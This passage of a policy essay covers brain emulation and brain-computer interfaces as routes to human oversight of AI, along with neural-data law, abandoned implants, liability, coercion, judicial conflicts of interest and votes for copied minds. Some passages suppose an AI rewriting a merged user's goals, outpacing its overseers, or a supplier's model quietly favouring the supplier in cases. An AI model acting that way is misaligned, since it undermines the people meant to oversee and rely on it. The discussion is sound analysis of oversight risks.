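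Someone might survive a merger but lose control because an AI had rewritten their goals. They might also die in the process and leave a successor who faithfully pursued their original goals, which would preserve human values but not the human who held them. Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions* argues that even Altman's good outcome would mean the complete disappearance of humanity. That conclusion assumes that everybody merges and that the results are no longer human, but Altman's phrase "design our own descendants" makes it fair to ask whether humanity would disappear.

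### Emulation as a safety strategy

Whole brain emulation avoids several of these difficulties. A successful emulation would start with a particular person's values, so nobody would have to train them into a machine. It could also think much faster than a brain, so thousands of emulated inspectors might supervise AI systems at the systems' own pace. Governments also understand human motives far better than those of an artificial mind.

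Copying would weaken some of these advantages. If a company owned the emulation of one loyal engineer, it could run 10,000 copies, none of them likely to leak information or refuse an order. A government could do the same with a soldier. The protection that now comes from needing many willing people would disappear, even though every worker was in some sense human.

Editing is a greater threat to the values themselves. An owner could make small changes to many copies, keep whichever obeyed best and repeat. After enough rounds, the emulation might retain the engineer's memories and manner but few of the engineer's scruples. Speed could change values without any editing. An emulation running 1,000 times faster than a brain would live through 10,000 years in a decade, and nobody knows how that would affect a mind. Unedited human values are not always safe either, since old age would not end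 an emulated dictator's rule.

Research towards emulation might also speed up AI. Scientists who worked out how the brain learns could use the same principles to build a brain-like AI long before they could copy a whole person. Bostrom considered this a serious danger, because such a system might have human-like abilities without any person's values. He also noted that more efficient artificial minds would probably follow emulation. A society that took this route would therefore face two dangerous transitions, and he found it very unclear whether the total risk would be lower.

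The most capable AI systems were developed with little use of detailed brain maps, so brain research probably speeds up AI less than Bostrom feared in 2014. But emulation is now even less likely to arrive before very capable AI. The neuroscientists surveyed in 2025 thought a human emulation was about a century away. If AI shortens that wait dramatically, it will have become very capable before any emulation exists to supervise it.

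### Better overseers, and whether they could arrive in time

Merger could still help people oversee AI, even if it doesn't let them keep pace with it. Erler and Müller describe proposals for an adviser that would monitor someone's physical and mental state and warn them when tiredness or bias was likely to distort a decision. An official checking two hundred awards could learn which ones they had approved without fully concentrating. The adviser could also ask Socratic questions that make the official think harder, instead of supplying the answer. This would suit oversight better than an assistant that recommends a winner, because the official would have to form a view of the bid.

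The hardware for such monitoring is not yet good enough. Researchers dispute how reliably headbands measure attention, and even a headband that detects attention may not distinguish concentration on work from concentration on a phone. Mint reports studies in which stimulation through a headset slightly improved concentration and memory. Much of the likely benefit comes from software that needs no link to the brain. An assistant on a screen can already put the original evidence beside a summary, show how uncertain it is, and draw on several sources.

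Implants for healthy people are still some years away. Neuralink's president, DJ Seo, wants to give one to an "otherwise healthy person" by 2030, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Calls Neuralink 'Jesus-Level Technology'*. Even then, one volunteer would be far from a profession of enhanced overseers. In August 2024 Musk said the cyborg future was 10 to 15 years off (2034 to 2039). In 2026 he guessed that AI might exceed the sum of human intelligence in about five years. Both are rough guesses from someone with companies in both fields, but if they are right, merger would come at least three years after AI overtakes human intelligence, too late to keep humans in control.

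More money could speed up the development of brain interfaces. Mint cites figures showing that venture investment in neurotechnology reached $2.3 billion in 2025, nearly eight times as much as a decade earlier. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Trent McConaghy on AI & Brain-Computer Interface Accelerationism*, the technologist Trent McConaghy proposes accelerating this work so that people can compete with superintelligence. But however much investors spend, surgeons still need years to find out whether an implant is safe in the long term.

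Advanced AI might design much better interfaces than people can, but people would then rely on the AI to build the device meant to protect them from it, and they might not be able to check the design. In Kokotajlo's terms, they would have handed over trust before the merger began. Governments could instead hold AI back until interfaces improve, but if they could enforce that limit, they would already have much of the control that merger was meant to secure.

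## Laws and institutions for people joined to AI

A person joined to an AI would fall under several bodies of law at once. Medical-device rules cover the implant, privacy law covers the data it records, and laws written for unaided human minds govern the user's contracts, work and voting. Most of the gaps lie between these bodies of law. Some already matter, whether or not merger ever lets anyone keep pace with AI, because people use brain-reading headsets and experimental implants today.

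### What a brain recording reveals

Neural data is information measured from the brain or the rest of the nervous system. In *Chilean Supreme Court ruling on the protection of brain activity*, Cornejo-Plaza, Cippitani and Pasquino (2024) reported that it had been used in research to identify people's age, sex and sexual orientation. They regarded reading thoughts and predicting intentions as science fiction or early laboratory work.

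In the Universitat Oberta de Catalunya interview *We don't need new neurorights, we should develop the ones we have*, the legal scholar Jan Christoph Bublitz describes a way for companies to profit from brain monitoring that is already technically feasible. A company monitors people's brain activity while they play a game, tests how they react to red cars, and learns preferences they may not have known they had. Unlike answers to a survey, these reactions are involuntary.

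In 2021 Chile became the first country to protect neural data in its constitution, with an amendment that requires the law to safeguard brain activity and the information derived from it. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had helped initiate the amendment, bought a headset from the American company Emotiv and chose its free licence. As The Transmitter's *Govern neurodata by how it’s used, not where it’s from* (2026) reports, the licence let Emotiv keep and share his recordings but gave him no access to them. Emotiv argued that he had consented and that its research data were anonymous. In August 2023 the Supreme Court ordered the company to delete all the data it had stored from his use of the device.

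The ruling clearly covers stored recordings. Stanford Law School's *Even Chile's Neurorights Leave Inferred Mental Data in a Gray Zone* points out that it is less clear whether the ruling covers the scores and profiles that software derives from them. The court also told Chile's health authority to make sure the headset complied with the law. In 2024 the authority concluded that the headset was not a medical device, because Emotiv did not market it for diagnosis or treatment. The headset therefore fell outside the authority's ordinary powers. The Senate has passed a bill with detailed rules, which a lower-house committee was still considering in April 2026.

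American states have amended their privacy laws instead. Colorado's law, in force since August 2024, was the first. Mondaq's *You Read My Mind* explains that the law covers biological data, including neural data, only if a company uses or intends to use the data for identification. A company that measures how bored a known customer is could argue that it is not identifying anyone. Colorado's privacy act also excludes people acting as employees, so it would not protect an official who uses an implant at work.

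California's law, in force since January 2025, has no such identification test. But its definition of neural data excludes data inferred from non-neural information, such as eye movements. Companies also do not need users' consent in advance, so users have to ask a company to limit its use of their neural data. In 2026 California also banned employers from using workplace surveillance tools to collect workers' neural data, with an exception for safety, as Blank Rome's *The BR Privacy, Security & AI Download* (2026) reports. Delaware will add neural data to its list of sensitive data in January 2027.

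At the federal level, Senator Chuck Schumer and two colleagues introduced the MIND Act in September 2025. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sens. Cantwell, Schumer, Markey Introduce Legislation to Shield Americans’ Brain Data* (2025), the bill would direct the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main consumer protection agency, to study brain data protection and propose best practices. It would also bar federal agencies from using neurotechnology in ways that conflict with the resulting guidance, but it would not regulate companies directly. The bill went to the Senate's commerce committee, and Modern Action's *MIND Act of 2025* lists no scheduled vote.

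The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Schumer could reintroduce it with better prospects, because Democrats won both chambers in November and re-elected him as their Senate leader (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). A different federal bill could weaken existing protections. Mondaq's *The SECURE Data Act* describes a House proposal for a national privacy standard that would broadly override state privacy laws.

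The Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology, which UNESCO's 194 member states adopted in November 2025, has the widest definition of what needs protection. It covers neural data, as well as eye tracking, heart rate and skin conductance when someone could use them to infer a mental state. It also calls for explicit consent or another legal basis before anyone collects such data. But the Recommendation is not legally binding, as Inside Privacy's *UNESCO Adopts First Global Framework on Neurotechnology Ethics* notes, so its effect depends on national laws.

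### The dispute over neurorights

Neurorights are proposed human rights that would specifically protect the brain and mind. *Cognitive frontiers* lists several, including rights to mental privacy, control over one's own identity, and fair access to mental augmentation. Their best-known advocate is the neuroscientist Rafael Yuste, who helped write Chile's amendment. Cornejo-Plaza and colleagues favour neurorights because data protection law deals with isolated pieces of data and not with what someone can infer from them.

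Bublitz thinks the campaign is misguided. People already have a right to freedom of thought, and EU law has protected mental integrity since 2000. He worries that new rights could be weaker than existing ones. International law treats freedom of thought as absolute, but a new statute on mental privacy would probably make exceptions for the police. Yuste told Spichak that some of the criticism is "poorly informed" (*The Controversial Push for New Brain and Neurorights*, 2025).

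The Emotiv case supports both sides to some extent. Stanford Law School reports the argument that ordinary privacy law could have produced much of the same result, but adds that the amendment gave information derived from brain activity constitutional status. Five years after the amendment, Chile still has no clear regulator for consumer headsets. Existing rights also leave this gap, since they are broad and mostly bind governments rather than companies. Whichever set of rights a country chooses, it still needs detailed duties for companies and an agency to enforce them.

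Bublitz himself wants a new legal ban on any intervention that reveals or alters thoughts without consent, and he suggests that governments consider a moratorium on non-medical brain implants. But Zhukoff (2026), in *Chile's 2021 constitutional neurorights amendment*, warns that a state which claims authority to protect its citizens' minds from foreign influence could use the same claim to control them.

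The Transmitter proposes regulating neural data based on how people use it, regardless of its source. This would suit merger particularly well, because an AI assistant might infer someone's mood from their typing as accurately as from electrodes.

### What device regulators can control

American regulators would have authority over an implant for healthy people, whereas Emotiv's headset escaped regulators in Chile. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates products intended to affect the structure or function of the body, even if they treat no disease. The agency would weigh the risks of surgery against the benefit to the user. Since 2023, companies that make connected devices have also had to show how they will find and fix security flaws.

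The FDA has less control over an implant after approving it. A surgeon may generally put an implant approved for paralysis into a healthy person, although the company may not promote that use. The FDA would review the decoder as part of the device, but would probably treat a general-purpose AI assistant as ordinary software, even if the user consulted it by thought all day. The FTC has the main responsibility for overseeing sales of the implant's recordings. Antonopoulos explains in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy* that the FTC cannot directly regulate medical devices and has to judge unfair or deceptive practices case by case.

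EU device law also covers some products without a medical purpose. Cornejo-Plaza and colleagues suggest that it would have controlled the Emotiv headset more strictly, but the law's list of such products covers equipment that stimulates the brain, not headsets that only record its activity. The European Institute of Bioethics' *Brain Computer Interfaces (BCIs) Recommendations to the European Commission* recommends that the law distinguish clearly between therapy and enhancement. That would help regulators decide how much surgical risk to accept, since a healthy user has less to gain.

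Carter (2026), in *Cognitive Sovereignty and the Neurosecurity Governance Gap*, argues that even a well-organised state can miss the central danger. In Singapore, one agency protects personal data, another checks that devices are physically safe, and another defends networks. Suppose somebody alters an implant's feedback so that its user becomes slightly more willing to take risks. The data remain private, the brain tissue is unharmed and the network keeps running, so the change passes all three agencies' tests. An outsider who did this would probably be committing a computer crime. The gap is more serious when the implant's maker does it through an update the user has agreed to.

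### Updates and abandoned implants

The company that makes an implant can usually update its software and can also stop supporting the device. Second Sight, a Californian company, sold retinal implants that gave blind people a crude form of vision. It discontinued them in 2019 and dismissed most of its staff in 2020. In 2022 the magazine IEEE Spectrum reported that more than 350 people had the company's implants and could no longer count on repairs or replacement parts. Curtis's *Safeguarding human agency in the age of neurotechnology* cites a 2022 Nature report about patients whose brain devices lost support when companies closed or withdrew.

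Losing a device can be worse when its user has come to think with it. Rita Leggett, an Australian with severe epilepsy, received an experimental implant that warned her when a seizure was likely. *How I Became Myself After Merging with a Computer* (Gilbert, Ienca and Cook, 2023) describes how she came to regard it as part of herself. The company that made it ran out of money, and surgeons removed the implant although she wanted to keep it.

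The FDA can order a recall or require further studies, but it can't make a company stay in business. A user could sue a company for breaking its promise of support, but a bankrupt company seldom has the money to keep that promise. The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards an EU neurotechnology strategy* lists dependency and abandonment among the questions that clinical use raises.

A regulator could require companies to put money for maintenance into a trust before the first operation. If support cost a hypothetical $2,000 per user each year, supporting 350 people for 20 years would cost $14 million, or $40,000 each. Second Sight's implant sold for about $150,000, so adding this to the price would be a substantial but possible increase. The company could also deposit its designs and software with an independent body, which would release them if support ended.

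This arrangement works less well for the AI part of a joined system. The model runs on the provider's computers, and providers regularly replace old models with new ones. Even a successful provider could therefore take away something a user relies on to think.

Such a supplier would resemble a private regulator. Suppose 100,000 officials and lawyers rely on one model, and an update makes it more likely to flag small firms as suspicious. The supplier has in effect made a rule for all of them, which applies before any of them has formed an opinion. A public agency would usually have to consult people first and defend its reasons in court, while the supplier owes its users mostly what its terms of service promise. Dissatisfied customers can normally leave, but here leaving could mean surgery or months of learning to work differently.

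*Governing neuro-AI* (September 2026), from the European Commission's Ethics Advice Mechanism, argues that regulators should examine the whole system of devices, models, cloud services and business practices as well as the data. ERA Portal Austria's *Experts call for a new approach to Neuro-AI governance* (2026) reports that the Commission's advisers also want Europe to build public capacity to govern these systems. Basic protections for users would include notice of important updates, the right to stay on the old version for a fixed period, and a practical way to switch suppliers.

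### A contract signed through an implant

Suppose Ana, who runs a paving company in the United States, cannot speak or type. Her implant decodes what she wants to say, and an AI model from another company summarises her mail and drafts her replies. A supplier offers her asphalt at a fixed price for three years. The reply "I accept" goes out with her electronic signature. The market price then falls, and she loses $200,000. The table shows who would probably bear the loss under current American rules, which vary by state.

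| What went wrong | Ana | Implant maker | Model provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's summary left out an important clause | Bound by the contract | Not liable | Possibly liable for careless information, unless its terms exclude this |
| The decoder turned "reject" into "accept" | Probably bound, unless the seller should have noticed the mistake | Hard to sue, because the loss is purely financial | Not liable, unless its prediction caused the error |
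| The implant maker secretly took money to favour the seller | Can cancel if the seller was involved | Liable for fraud | Liable only if it took part |

Ana does badly in the first two cases because contract law judges agreement mainly by outward signs. Someone who signs without reading is usually bound, and American statutes on electronic transactions allow a person's software to make a contract that nobody reviewed. The law makes exceptions for some mistakes, particularly if the other party knew or had reason to know of the error.

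Product liability law gives her little help. Courts usually refuse to make manufacturers pay for a financial loss when a product has injured nobody and damaged no other property. In 2008 the Supreme Court blocked many state-law claims over devices that have passed the FDA's strictest review. The EU's new product liability rules, which apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, treat software and AI as products and can make a manufacturer liable for harmful updates. But they cover injury, damaged property and lost data, so they would not cover losses from a bad contract.

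Ana's case gets harder if recordings show that the command did come from her brain. Erler and Müller ask whether a user would then be fully responsible, since an automatic thought that the user had little control over might have triggered it. They suggest that better design may not be enough and that the law may need new provisions.

The implant maker can best prevent the error, by asking for a separate confirmation before the implant sends anything binding. A sensible rule would make the maker bear the loss if it could not prove that Ana had confirmed. But the maker might need her brain recordings to prove this, and privacy law may entitle her to have them deleted. The law could allow the maker to keep only the signals that accompany a signature, for a limited time and with a copy for Ana.

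### Employers, armies and the right to refuse

UNESCO's Recommendation rejects open and implicit coercion to use neurotechnology. For workplace use, it calls for consultation with employees, individual consent and the right to withdraw at any time. Some binding laws already address the most direct coercion. Since 2006, Wisconsin has forbidden anyone to require another person to have a microchip implanted, and several other American states have passed similar laws.

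Indirect pressure is harder to ban. Suppose an office has 100 officials and promotes the 20 who close the most cases. Thirty volunteer for an implant, and each then closes 30 per cent more cases. Most of the promotions go to them, so the others have reason to get implants too. Once everybody has one, the office still promotes only 20 people, but all 100 have accepted the surgical risk. The office gets more work done without ordering anyone to get an implant.

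American law has a partial model for protecting workers who refuse implants. A 2008 law generally bars employers from using genetic information when they hire, pay or promote people. A legislature could extend the ban to neural data and to whether someone has an implant, but employers could still reward output. Protecting workers who refuse would therefore also require limiting workloads to what a competent person without an implant could handle.

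Soldiers have less freedom to refuse because they must obey orders, and Erler and Müller think pressure to use invasive devices is most likely in the armed forces. American commanders have ordered troops to take approved vaccines and punished some who refused. No army is known to have ordered brain implants for enhancement, but regulatory approval of the implants could make such an order easier to defend. A legislature that wanted to prevent such orders would have to pass a law protecting soldiers who refuse, including from loss of rank or pay.

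If only rich people can afford an enhancement that works, they will gain a further advantage in education and employment. UNESCO asks governments to ensure that their rules on enhancement do not worsen inequality. Public subsidies would narrow the gap but make it harder for workers to refuse an implant, because an employer could point out that it is free. Governments should therefore protect the right to refuse before they subsidise access.

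### Officials who depend on a supplier

Conflict-of-interest rules mainly cover money and family ties. An American federal judge who owns a single share in a company must normally withdraw from its case. An ordinary paid subscription to that company's AI is not usually a financial interest, even if the judge uses it to read briefs and draft opinions. Judges must also withdraw when people could reasonably question their impartiality. A court could apply this broader rule to dependence on an AI supplier, but that would be new. Members of Congress have to disclose their finances but largely decide for themselves whether a personal interest should stop them from voting.

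A judge joined to an AI model would have a conflict of interest when hearing a competition case against the model's supplier, even if nobody offered a bribe. The company could withdraw the service, and it might be able to tell from its logs which way the judge was leaning. The model might also present the company's arguments a little more favourably than the other side's, even if nobody had designed it to.

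A useful declaration would identify the AI's supplier, who pays for the service, who can read its logs and when it was last updated. It would also specify whether the AI finds documents, drafts text or recommends decisions. The judge would not have to publish any neural data. The court could prohibit updates during the case and let experts for both sides run the same briefs through the model with the parties' names swapped.

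The duty to disclose should depend on the advice an official receives, not on whether they have an implant. Otherwise, a judge who speaks through an implant because of paralysis would have to reveal medical details, while a colleague who follows a phone's recommendations would not have to reveal anything. Albania's Constitutional Court has held that officials remain responsible for what they do through AI. That principle would also apply to an official with an implant, but the public would not learn from it who supplied the advice.

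Judges could not avoid conflicts of interest by withdrawing from cases if nearly all of them depended on the same few AI suppliers. American courts already let a judge with a conflict hear a case when every available judge has the same conflict, but this would be a poor rule for routine cases. A court system could run its own AI, or keep some judges who work without one. Withdrawal is even less suitable for legislators because it leaves their voters unrepresented, so they would have to rely more on disclosure and independent sources of advice.

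### Votes for copied minds

American voting law already restricts who may help a voter. Someone who needs help because of a disability may choose almost anyone, but not their employer, an official of their union, or an agent of either. The law was written for human helpers and does not settle whether an employer may supply the AI through which a person votes.

Whole brain emulation would create a greater difficulty, because one voter could be copied into thousands. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom argue that digital minds could copy themselves extremely fast, and that this would strain political arrangements that developed around slow human reproduction.

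Today an emulation could not vote, because scanning destroys the brain and the original person would be legally dead. If the emulation is the same person, the law would have taken the vote from a citizen who still exists. But a legislature that restored the vote would also have to decide how to treat copies.

A town's 100,000 voters might reject a proposal by 52,000 to 48,000. If one supporter then made 5,000 copies of herself who all agreed with her, and each copy had a vote, the proposal would win a second vote by 53,000 to 52,000. Anyone who could afford enough copies could buy the result.

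The town could instead make the supporter and her copies share one vote, which would leave the original result unchanged. This seems fair on the day she makes them. But after 30 years of separate lives and jobs, each copy would still have about a five-thousandth of a neighbour's vote, which few people would consider equal.

A waiting period of 18 years, the usual voting age, would give the copies time to become different people. The law would have to count calendar years, because an emulation that ran 1,000 times faster than a brain would live through 18 years in less than a week. A buyer could still plan 18 years ahead, so the town would also need to limit how many copies people could make. That limit would give the state control over reproduction, a power that governments have abused before.

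None of these rules would help if somebody owned the copies. A secret ballot protects voters by hiding their choice from people who could punish them. But the owner of an emulation could read its memory to learn how it voted, or show the ballot to a test copy before the election and edit the original if the copy didn't vote as the owner wanted. Before giving digital citizens the vote, a legislature would therefore have to make sure that nobody could own or secretly alter them.
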